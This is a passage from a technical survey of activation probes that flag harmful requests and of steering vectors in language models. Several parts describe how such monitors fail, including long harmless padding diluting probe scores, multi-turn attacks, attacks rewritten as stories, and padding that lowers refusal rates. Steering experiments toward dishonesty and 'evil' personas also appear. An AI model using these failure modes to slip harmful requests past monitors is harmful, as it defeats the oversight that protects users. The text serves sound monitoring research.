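Averaging within each window reduces the false alarms that the maximum causes. With equal weights, a stray token that scores +6 among tokens at −1 gives a window average of −0.3 and no alarm, while the 50-token request still gives +2. Taking the maximum over windows prevents dilution, because text outside a window can't lower that window's score. False alarms can still accumulate, since longer texts have more windows. And if only one or two tokens in a request score high, averaging over the window can hide them too.

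A simpler rule keeps the linear probe fitted with the mean, but scores a text by the highest value that a moving average of the probe's outputs reaches. Each new token gets half the weight in this average, and all earlier tokens share the other half. The table compares these rules and two other combinations.

| Pooling in fitting | Pooling in use | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
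|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear) | Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Mean (linear) | Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.5% |
| Attention | Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Maximum | Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | Maximum | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Rolling window | Rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
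| Rolling window | Maximum | 8.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Attention, with long texts | Attention | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The linear probes may be weaker than they need to be, because the researchers had tuned their training setup for larger probes, but that can't explain a jump from 14% to 99%.

The table also shows that a rolling-window probe's false alarms are far from independent along the text. The probe flagged 0.7% of short prompts. Even if the long prompts were only 100 times as long, independent false alarms would have led it to flag about half of them, but it flagged 1.2%. Its false alarms must therefore depend mostly on what a prompt is about. By contrast, the probe with 20 heads did even worse on long prompts than this calculation predicts.

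Other companies use similar designs. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Anthropic's probe uses a rolling mean or a moving average, and OpenAI's uses attention pooling with a decay.

### Fitting on long texts instead

The direct solution is to include long texts in the fitting data, which increased training cost 22-fold. The attention probe fitted this way (last row of the table) had a weighted test error of 2.38%, compared with 2.50% to 2.64% for the best probes fitted only on short texts.

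These totals match the published error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the error would be about 3.9% for the probe fitted on long texts and 3.6% to 4.2% for the probes fitted on short texts. With either weight, fitting on long texts had no clear advantage over using a better pooling rule.

A weighted total can also hide a serious failure. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks still had a test error of 3.53%, less than one percentage point above the rolling-window probe's, because its low false positive rates offset most of the missed attacks in the total. A builder who expects long prompts therefore needs separate error rates for them.

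Fitting a probe on long texts can be practical. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* uses a probe fitted on 52,387 agent conversations with a total of 2.1 billion tokens, the longest with about 221,000. The probe updates a small memory at each token instead of pooling scores at the end, so the compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the conversation.

The researchers also tested it on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of more than a million tokens. At a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, it flagged 0.56% of these sessions, while a probe with attention pooling flagged 1.62%. The 0.56% rate is a good result for texts several times longer than any in the fitting data, but the test covers only false alarms, and ordinary coding is easier to recognise as harmless than security work.

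Long texts also need more precise labels, because a single label on a conversation of 100,000 tokens doesn't show which tokens it is based on. The same study divided each conversation into separate requests, actions and explanations and labelled each one. In a matched comparison, probes fitted on these labels located harmful requests with a partial AUROC of 0.900, against 0.641 for probes fitted on one label per conversation. The single label was slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947. Interrupting an agent at the right moment therefore requires the detailed labels, but reviewing finished conversations may not.

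An easier way to vary length is to cut the existing texts. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) fitted attention probes on reasoning texts cut off at random points, so that the probes would predict the model's final answer from any amount of the text. This should help when a probe runs while the model is still writing. Cutting can't produce texts longer than the originals, so it doesn't replace fitting on long texts when the application has much longer ones.

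### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe can leave some cases to another model. Kramár and colleagues combined their rolling-window probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. Only prompts that score in between go to the language model, which reads the text with instructions for spotting attacks.

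To find good thresholds, the researchers start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then switch prompts to the probe from the two ends of its score range, where it is most confident. At each step they choose the end that adds the least error per language model call avoided. Error can even fall, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

A cascade that used a probe first and Gemini 2.5 Flash second had a lower test error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. At the setting with the lowest error, the probe passed 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, and about 3% according to an appendix. The exact size of the improvement is unclear because the uncertainty ranges of most settings overlap and the researchers compared the settings on the test data. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that both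 Google DeepMind and Anthropic have deployed cascades that start with a probe.

A cascade can't correct for a badly pooled probe, because dilution doesn't move the probe's scores into the uncertain range between the two thresholds. In the first example, the harmful text of 100,000 tokens scores almost the same as a harmless one, so it falls below the lower threshold and never reaches the language model. The language model doesn't check false alarms above the upper threshold either, unless the builder sends it those cases too.

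The language models used as text classifiers in the second stage also miss more in very long transcripts, though the effect depends on the model. In the Gemini tests, the small Flash-Lite model missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, while Flash missed 9% of short attacks and 6% of long ones.

Better pooling left two other problems unsolved. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, which start with innocent questions and become harmful over several messages. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story, but only 2.4% of attacks altered with publicly known tricks.

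Flash alone missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the rewritten ones, so even sending everything to this language model would leave many undetected. The linear probe with the moving average caught more of both kinds than Flash, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The fitting data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may explain some of the difficulty.

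### Pooling errors and changed hidden states

A longer text can also change the hidden states, which no pooling rule can undo. The Gemini results suggest that this was not the main cause of the missed long attacks. Two pairs of probes in the table were fitted the same way and differed only in the pooling applied when they were used. Switching from the mean to the highest moving average reduced misses on long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, and switching from attention to the maximum reduced them from 87.9% to zero. The states of individual tokens must therefore still have contained the information needed to detect these attacks.

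Some of these catches were probably accidental. A probe that flags 44% of harmless long prompts will also flag many long attacks because of the surrounding code. But the moving-average probe flagged only 13.5% of harmless long prompts and caught 98.3% of the attacks, so most of its catches must be due to the request. The pairs are also not perfectly matched, because the threshold and starting point were chosen separately for each row.

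The cause of the extra false alarms is less clear. The number of tokens alone could produce them, but tokens deep inside a long text might also have states that score higher. Error rates for whole prompts can't distinguish between these explanations.

A probe on the last token doesn't pool anything, but the model's own attention is also a weighted average, so it can dilute a short request in the hidden state the probe reads. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) studied this kind of dilution in 15 language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. They surrounded unsafe passages with harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, the share of unsafe texts detected fell from 76.0% to 25.1%.

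They then filled the same lengths with repetitions of the unsafe passage, so that length grew without dilution. Detection fell much less, from 85.4% to 67.5%. In six of the models, the share of the deciding token's attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5 when the filler was harmless. Hiding everything except the unsafe passage raised these models' detection rate from 47.8% to 70.2%. Dilution therefore reduced detection more than length did, but it happened inside the model, changing the hidden state before a probe could read it. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) also reports that attention to the relevant text collapses as the context grows.

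As one remedy, Chen and colleagues propose splitting the text into pieces and classifying each separately. This resembles a rolling window, except that the model processes each piece without the surrounding text. It can correct dilution in the hidden states, but it takes extra computation and could miss an attack whose parts are harmless on their own.

Earlier text can also change what a direction represents. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions in Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. For questions on that topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", the direction then ranked false answers above true ones. For general questions about science and the model's identity, the ranking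 stayed mostly intact.

Both kinds of question followed the same conversation, so length can't explain the difference. The subject of the conversation mattered, and a maximum or a rolling window would not correct the reversal. The fitting data had even included prompts that told the model to give opposite answers, which were meant to make the direction more robust.

Evidence from real tasks is harder to interpret. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, both probes and language models became worse at detection when more tokens came before the part to be classified. But only 29 conversations had at least 128,000 preceding tokens, and they differed in content from the shorter ones. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that padding changes how often models refuse requests. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from 80% to about 40%, while GPT-4.1-nano's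 rose. This suggests that long contexts alter the hidden states that lead to refusals, although the study didn't measure those states.

A builder can test for the two causes by comparing the scores of a harmful request's tokens when the request is alone and when it is inside long texts. If the request comes first, later text can't affect its hidden states, so if the probe stops flagging it, the pooling rule caused the miss. If the request comes last, lower scores on the same tokens mean the states have changed. The long Gemini attacks include both positions, but the miss rates above combine them. If the token scores stay the same, a different pooling rule may be enough. If they fall, the builder has to add long texts to the fitting data or run the model on shorter pieces.

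## Taking a steering vector from one setting to another

Engineers usually extract a steering vector from one kind of text and apply it to another. They extract it from contrasting texts at a chosen layer, using either one token per text or an average over many. To apply it, they choose a strength and which tokens to change, usually every token of the answer in free-form writing. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, extracted their vectors at a single answer letter and then steered whole answers. Vectors often still work on average in the new setting, but their effect on any one prompt is much harder to predict.

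### Effects that vary and reverse

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was an early broad test. The researchers extracted vectors from 40 datasets of two-option questions, using chat versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. They measured the log-odds that the model picks the answer showing the behaviour, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A vector's steerability is the slope of a line fitted to these log-odds against steering strength. A slope of 1 means that each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2.7.

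The slope varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. In several datasets it was negative for almost half the questions, meaning that the vector made the intended answer to those questions less likely.

One cause was whether the intended answer was labelled A or B. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter showed the behaviour, which should have stopped the vectors from promoting a letter. Even so, the models were easier to steer towards A in some datasets and towards B in others. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the intended answer by 1 and also adds 1.5 to the log-odds of B over A. The log-odds then rise by 2.5 when the intended answer is B and fall by 0.5 when it is A. If the intended answers are split evenly between A and B, the average effect is still +1, even though the vector lowers the log-odds of the intended answer on half the questions.

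The researchers also tried their vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the ordinary prompts mostly kept working, but less well on average, especially in Qwen, and they failed for several behaviours. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't already show.

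Tan and colleagues judge a transferred vector by dividing its slope by the slope of a vector fitted in the new setting. A transferred slope of 0.4 is good if the locally fitted vector reaches 0.5, but poor if it reaches 2. The ratio means little when the local slope is close to zero, because there is little effect to transfer.

### Predicting reliability from the fitting data

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 datasets on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Two properties of the fitting data predicted which datasets steering would work well on.

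One factor is how closely the examples agree. Each example gives a difference $d_i$ between its positive and negative hidden states, and the steering vector $v$ is the mean of these differences. The invented data below show two sets of four differences, with the cosine between each difference and the mean of its set (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions).

| Example | Differences that agree | Cosine with mean | Differences that conflict | Cosine with mean |
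|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.89 | (3, 0) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 0.89 | (3, 0) | 1.00 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 0.89 | (−1, 2) | −0.45 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0.89 | (−1, −2) | −0.45 |
| Mean | (2, 0) | | (1, 0) | |

In the first set, the second entries cancel and the mean keeps what the examples share. In the second set, the mean also looks usable, but adding it moves examples 3 and 4 away from their positive states. If half the differences were (3, 0) and half were (−3, 0), the mean would be zero.

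Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose every difference has length 1 and the average cosine between two of them is $c$. With many examples,

$$\|v\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j d_i \cdot d_j \approx c, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{d_i \cdot v}{\|v\|} = \|v\| \approx \sqrt{c}.$$

If $c$ is 0.04, the average example has a cosine of only 0.2 with the vector, whether there are a thousand examples or a million. Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from different samples of 200 to 500 examples were almost identical, with cosines above 0.99. So getting the same vector from different samples is no evidence that it steers reliably.

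The other predictor is how well the positive and negative states separate along the steering vector. The researchers measure this with $d'$, the distance between the class means in standard deviations. For normal distributions with equal spread, a $d'$ of 4 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.998 and a $d'$ of 1 to 0.76. The two predictors were correlated, but one can be high while the other is low. For example, if every positive state is exactly 2 units above its negative partner but the prompts are spread over 20 units, the differences agree perfectly and the classes still overlap.

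Braun (2025) concludes in a master's thesis on the same question, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that a single fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. The problem with some datasets may be simpler. Tan and colleagues also suggest that what a dataset treats as one behaviour may be several behaviours for the model. The conflicting differences in the table would fit that explanation. A builder can calculate both predictors before steering, though the evidence for them comes from two-option questions on one fairly old model.

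### The fitting text and the setting of use

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether it matters which texts a vector comes from.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for an "evil" persona from three kinds of text. Descriptions state a character's nature and pose a situation ("If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet"), dialogues stop just before the character speaks, and narration continues a story. For each kind, the model wrote the continuations, a judge model kept those that clearly showed the persona or its opposite, and the researchers averaged hidden states over the generated tokens. The cosine similarity between any two of the three vectors was below 0.5 in both models tested, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B.

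The table shows how many points each vector added to Apertus-8B's evil score, which runs from 0 to 100, with the standard deviation across answers. The combined vector pools all three kinds of text.

| Vector extracted from | Used on descriptions | Used on dialogues | Used on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 25.9 ± 32.0 | 14.5 ± 25.3 | 14.8 ± 28.0 |
| Dialogues | 12.7 ± 25.4 | 18.6 ± 26.4 | 5.3 ± 17.0 |
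| Narration | 23.0 ± 29.9 | 11.1 ± 22.1 | 21.3 ± 28.7 |
| Combined | 21.2 ± 31.6 | 15.6 ± 25.4 | 16.5 ± 28.5 |

Each kind of text responds most to its own vector. The average effect is 21.9 points for a matching vector and 13.6 for one from another kind of text, leaving out the combined vector. But the spreads are larger than most of the effects. With the study's usual 200 answers to 20 prompts, the standard error of a cell is between 2 and 7 points, depending on how similar the answers to the same prompt are. The gap between 25.9 and 23.0 could easily be noise, though the gap between 21.3 and 5.3 is harder to dismiss.

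Matching vectors had no such advantage in OLMo-3, where they added 11.9 points on average and vectors from other settings added 12.3. Only descriptions responded most to their own vector. Dialogues responded strongly to all three vectors (19 to 26 points) and narration weakly (4 to 7). When the researchers repeated the OLMo-3 experiment with another judge model, dialogues and narration responded most to their own vectors and descriptions did not, so the ranking of vectors for a given setting is evidently unreliable.

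Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, steered three models to be more open about what influenced their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a hidden grading hint, and checked whether the models mentioned the cue in their reasoning. Steering had a reliable effect only in Gemma-3 12B, where the share of answers that mentioned the professor rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA.

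When a steering vector was moved to a new cue or question set, its effect correlated strongly with that of a vector fitted there (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across question sets). It correlated only weakly with the same vector's effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). Some vectors that had no effect where they were fitted worked elsewhere.

Part of the high correlation is an artefact, because borrowed and local vectors were tested on the same questions and compared with the same unsteered answers. When they were tested on separate halves of the questions, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall from 1 to sampling noise. Their correction for this noise gives values consistent with 1, though the estimate for the cues is imprecise. Each vector also acted at its own layer, which accounts for part of the difference between settings.

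The two studies mostly compare different things. Consider two invented settings and a vector fitted in each:

| | Effect in setting 1 | Effect in setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector fitted in setting 1 | 25 | 5 |
| Vector fitted in setting 2 | 20 | 10 |

Each setting responds most to its own vector, as in Apertus. But both vectors have much larger effects in setting 1, so the first thing to know when predicting a vector's effect is where it will be used. This pattern arises if the vectors share a component that one setting responds to strongly, and each also has a smaller component that adds to the effect only in the setting the vector came from. In OLMo-3, a setting's own vector seems to have hardly any advantage over the other.

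The size of that advantage probably depends on how much the texts differ. Nguyen and colleagues changed the cue or the question set, but the model was always reasoning about a multiple-choice question. When they built vectors for the four cues from templates at the same layer, the average cosine similarity between them was 0.71 to 0.88. A character description and a story differ more, and their vectors were less alike.

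Cosine similarity alone is a poor guide to whether two vectors have similar effects. Nguyen and colleagues also found vectors by optimisation, searching directly for ones that made the desired text likely. These were nearly at right angles to the mean-difference vectors but had about the same effect. Vectors with similar scores can also produce different behaviour. In OLMo-3, vectors from descriptions produced more evil acts committed out of wounded pride, while those from dialogues produced more committed in the name of an ideal and very little sadism.

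Net effects can hide reversals here too, so a builder who wants dependable steering needs to know how many answers changed in each direction. In Gemma-3 12B, the gain on GPQA was 6 points because 22% of answers began to mention the professor and 16% stopped. On MMLU, 29% began to and 3% stopped.

### Extracting from the prompt or the answer

Braun and colleagues also compared vectors taken from the answer letter with vectors taken from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. To get contrasting states at the prompt, they added instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Across seven such methods, vectors fitted on the same questions had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86, but no method clearly steered better than the others.

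In free-form answers, extracting a steering vector just one token earlier or later can greatly change how often steering succeeds. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts, such as a fear of marriage or expertise in an academic field. They extracted vectors at four template tokens at the end of the prompt: a marker that opens the header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The table gives the share of concepts they steered successfully.

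| Token used for extraction | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% |

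A builder who tried only the line break would conclude that most fears can't be steered, and would underestimate how steerable moods are after trying only the opening marker. Half the fitting prompts begin with an instruction to adopt the concept. At each layer, the last row uses the template token that attends most to this instruction, which raised the average success rate to 78.2%, from 61.3% for the best fixed token.

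This doesn't necessarily contradict Braun and colleagues, who measured small shifts between two given options, averaged over datasets. Davarmanesh and colleagues counted how often free-form answers expressed the concept. A weaker vector might still shift the odds between two answer letters without changing the subject of a paragraph. Since most steering is meant for free-form text, it makes sense to plan for the larger differences.

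### Averages and single tokens

Many steering vectors are computed from averages over whole answers but applied to one token at a time. Averages vary much less than single tokens. Suppose a token's score along the steering direction has a mean of +1 in honest answers and −1 in dishonest ones, and varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 5. Over 100 tokens, the standard deviation of the average is $5/\sqrt{100} = 0.5$. A threshold at 0 misclassifies 2% of the averages but 42% of the single tokens.

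Fitting a steering direction on averaged hidden states and then applying it to individual tokens is harmless if engineers add the same vector everywhere, but not if the amount of steering depends on each token's score. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They had Llama-3.3-70B answer questions under honest and dishonest system prompts, averaged the hidden states over each answer and fitted a logistic regression to get a direction and a threshold. They then tried to restore honesty under the dishonest prompt in three ways: adding a fixed vector, moving every token below the threshold to a target score, or reflecting those tokens across the threshold.

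The target score was $\mu + \alpha\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest averages. The best $\alpha$ was 36, the highest value tested. This is a strong push but a possible one, because $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of averages, which vary less than single-token scores. In the invented example, 36 standard deviations of averages is $36 \times 0.5 = 18$, or 3.6 standard deviations of single-token scores.

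Herbster and colleagues report that the direction still separates honest from dishonest states at the level of single tokens. The threshold was less dependable. On Llama, tokens from ordinary benchmark questions scored near or below it, so the target method changed many tokens that had nothing to do with lying, and the model did worse on those benchmarks.

The choice of which tokens to steer also mattered a great deal. The model scored 93 out of 100 for honesty under the honest prompt and 24 under the dishonest one.

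| Method | Honesty, steering prompt and answer | Honesty, steering the answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | 75 | 38 |
| Move to a target | 77 | 42 |
| Reflect across the threshold | 62 | 42 |

The direction was fitted only on answer tokens, but it worked much better when the researchers applied it to the prompt as well as the answer. One plausible reason is that answer tokens attend to the hidden states of the dishonest instruction. Steering the prompt changes those states directly, while steering only the answer has to counteract their influence at every token.

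The same honesty direction also transferred to quite different situations. On MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty under pressure, moving tokens to the target raised the score from 53.6% to 81.2%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which made it less honest, and a vector from the original model still raised its score from 46.2% to 79.4%.

In a social deduction game, steering the lying players towards honesty raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95%. This result is harder to interpret because the target method had also reduced Llama's general ability, which would also make the lying players lose more often.

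Moskvoretskii and colleagues transferred persona vectors between more distant versions of a model. They could extract the vectors after only 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Early vectors still steered the finished chat model, though later ones worked better. But in Apertus, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the chat model. The researchers scaled each vector to the average length of the steered model's hidden states so that strengths were comparable between versions.

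### Directions that detect but do not control

The weights of a probe that detects a property well may still make a poor steering vector, because the probe can rely on any feature that accompanies the property, including features that later layers don't use. In the earlier two-feature example, the difference between harmful and harmless texts was (1, 3), or one unit of content and three of format. If the model's behaviour depends only on content, an engineer who adds this vector also makes a large change to format that does nothing useful and may damage the text.

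Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B about 50 invented things ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and 50 real ones. From layer 5 on, a linear probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out questions, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

The mean difference between invented and real cases separated the two perfectly. Adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more. Amplifying a single feature that responded to unknown names had no effect on refusals, and neither did switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished invented from real cases.

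The probe may have detected something simpler than the model's knowledge, because most of the invented names look invented. Galeone and colleagues reply that one attention head also separated obscure real things from famous ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. But obscure names, like invented ones, are rare in training text, and the length of a name's starting vector alone gave 83% accuracy. If the probe mostly measures how rare a name is, it is less surprising that steering along its direction doesn't produce refusals.

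Galeone and colleagues also built directions from the model's output weights, which contain one vector for each token it can output. Their detection direction averages the vectors of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracts those of confident ones. Their refusal direction does the same with refusal words such as "cannot", subtracting words such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions is 0.12 in this model and ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. They treat this small, stable value as a signature of the gap between detection and control.

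The positive cosine between the two directions could come from overlap in their word lists. "I" counts positively in both, "The" counts negatively in both, and "It" has opposite signs. If the vectors of different words were unrelated and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The mean-difference direction is better evidence because it uses no word lists. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, and steering with it backfired.

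For comparison, the researchers studied whether the model wraps its output in code formatting. One direction from the output weights both detected the formatting and removed it from every answer. None of 100 random directions of the same length and none of 10 directions built from irrelevant word pairs affected the formatting. But a formatting direction built from hidden states was nearly at right angles to the one that worked, so the angle between a detector and a control direction doesn't show whether a behaviour can be steered. Galeone and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

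As a partial remedy, they also rotated their word-based detection direction 15° towards refusal. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. It's unclear how much the rotation contributed. In a smaller trial with 20 invented things, the unrotated direction raised refusals from 60% to 85% and the rotated one raised them to 90%, a difference of one question. They had to set the steering strength separately for each model, using 1 for Llama, 5 for Qwen and 15 for Gemma.

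Nguyen and colleagues found no link between detection and control either. On the four GPQA cues in Gemma-3 12B, the cue whose mention a probe detected best (AUROC 0.66) had the smallest steering effect, 1 percentage point, while one with an AUROC of 0.64 had the largest, 18 points. Those AUROCs are too close together to support much of a conclusion. The results are also compatible with those of Braun and colleagues, who measured separation along the steering vector itself, whereas a probe can use any direction that separates the classes. A direction that detects well is therefore only a candidate for steering. Before relying on it, a builder has to add it to the model's activations and compare its effect with that of random directions.

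## When steering changes the states it acts on

Engineers usually compute a steering vector on an unsteered model. Adding the vector changes the states that every later layer receives and that later tokens attend to, and the fitting data did not include these changed states. Whether that matters depends on how many layers and tokens the engineers steer, and on how large a vector they add.

### From one layer to the next

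Suppose engineers want to steer at layers 10 and 20. With simultaneous extraction, they run the contrasting texts through the unsteered model and compute both vectors from that pass. With sequential extraction, they compute the layer-10 vector first, then run the texts again with that vector added at layer 10 and compute the layer-20 vector from the second pass.

Simultaneous extraction can count the same difference twice, because the residual stream carries whatever was added at layer 10 on to layer 20. Suppose source texts (the kind engineers want to change) average 0 along some direction at both layers, while target texts average 4 at layer 10 and 6 at layer 20. The two vectors are then 4 and 6. If the layers in between pass the first vector on unchanged, the steered source texts average 10 at layer 20 instead of 6. Recomputing the layer 20 vector fixes this if only the source texts go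 through the steered model. They then average 4 at layer 20, so the second vector is 2 and brings them to 6.

*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes linear activation transport (Lin-AcT), an earlier method by Rodríguez and others that can be fitted in this sequential way. For each entry of the activation vector, Lin-AcT fits a multiplier and an offset that turn the distribution of source values into the distribution of target values. A steering vector has only the offset. If an entry has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in toxic text, and mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5 in harmless text, the map $z \mapsto 0.5z + 3$ matches the mean and standard deviation of the harmless text. Adding 3 would match the mean but leave the standard deviation at 1.

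Lin-AcT fits each layer's map separately. Rodríguez and colleagues say this creates "causal inconsistencies" between layers, and that recomputing the activations after each new map only partly resolves them. Even with recomputing, an early map is not adjusted for problems it causes in later layers.

Their own method, LinEAS, fits all the maps together. It runs source texts through the model with every map in place, runs target texts through the unmodified model, and minimises

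$$\sum_{\ell} \Delta(\text{steered source states at layer } \ell,\ \text{unsteered target states at layer } \ell).$$

The mismatch $\Delta$ compares the two sets one entry at a time, by sorting the values in each set and averaging the squared differences. Gradient descent adjusts all the maps at once, so the loss rises if an early map causes a mismatch later on. The maps are therefore fitted on the states that steering produces.

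LinEAS, fitted on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, reduced the rate of toxic output from Gemma-2-2B by a factor of 5.5. Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the poorer generalisation of earlier methods to separate fitting, but their comparison doesn't isolate that cause because the layer type also differed. They used the best type for each method, a normalisation layer for LinEAS and the attention output for Lin-AcT.

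### A comparison with three layers

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) compared simultaneous and sequential extraction. The TopoSteer method chooses which layers to steer based on how widely the differences between paired examples are spread at each layer. The researchers steered five models towards six personas with mean-difference vectors at strength 1, and measured the probability of the answer that matched the persona. The table shows the results for three layers chosen by TopoSteer.

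| Model | Unsteered | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7% | 80.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama-8B | 77.6% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3% | 61.1% | 61.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2% | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7% | 83.7% | 83.3% |

Sequential extraction did slightly worse in four of the five models. The study also tried four other ways of choosing layers. Across the 25 combinations of model and selection method that used three layers, sequential extraction scored higher in 13, and the average change was −0.2 percentage points.

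This is weaker evidence against recomputing than it looks, because the positive and negative texts both went through the steered model. Adding the same vector to both barely changes the difference between them. In the earlier example, the averages at layer 20 would become 4 and 10, so the second vector would still be 6 and the state would still overshoot. The result can change only if some layers respond differently to the two kinds of text.

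The sequential version also picked layers in order of their score, so the second layer it picked could be earlier in the network than the first. Steering at a later layer can't affect an earlier one, so in that case recomputing gives the same vector. The method also chose its layers again after each step, so the table mixes the effect of new vectors with the effect of using different layers.

Steering at only three layers, at strength 1, also limits how much errors can build up. If every layer had the same gap between source and target and passed on everything it received, three vectors would push the state three times too far and 32 vectors 32 times too far. *First-Order Steering* (2026) steered at all layers, using vectors derived from changes to a model's weights, and found that this helped some models but not others. It is unclear whether recomputing would have helped the others.

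### What happens to the vector in later layers

The overshoot in these examples depends on later layers passing the vector on intact, and sometimes they don't. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with a probe's weights at one layer changed the readings of probes on the next few layers, but the effect disappeared after that and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering a range of layers carried the effect through to the output. The paper suggests that the model repairs the change, as models sometimes do when researchers disable one of their parts. Probes fitted on unsteered states could misread steered ones, but the unchanged behaviour is evidence that the effect faded.

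Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found that a steering vector's effect can also change as it passes through later layers. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a vector at one layer at a time, then tracked how it shifted the hidden states at later layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shift at the next layer was nearly the same for every token, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average shift. The similarity then fell but stayed above 0.3. At each later layer, the shift was nearly at right angles to the vector trained at that layer. An early vector therefore doesn't reproduce a later one, so using both may double-count less than the example suggests.

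Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether the model still needs the vector after several layers have processed it. They added a vector at one layer and subtracted it again at a later one. If $c$ is everything that the layers in between computed in response, the state after subtraction is

$$(h + v + c) - v = h + c.$$

Any remaining effect must come from $c$. The researchers took the vectors from prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating words into Spanish, and used them to restore the task in prompts whose examples were shuffled.

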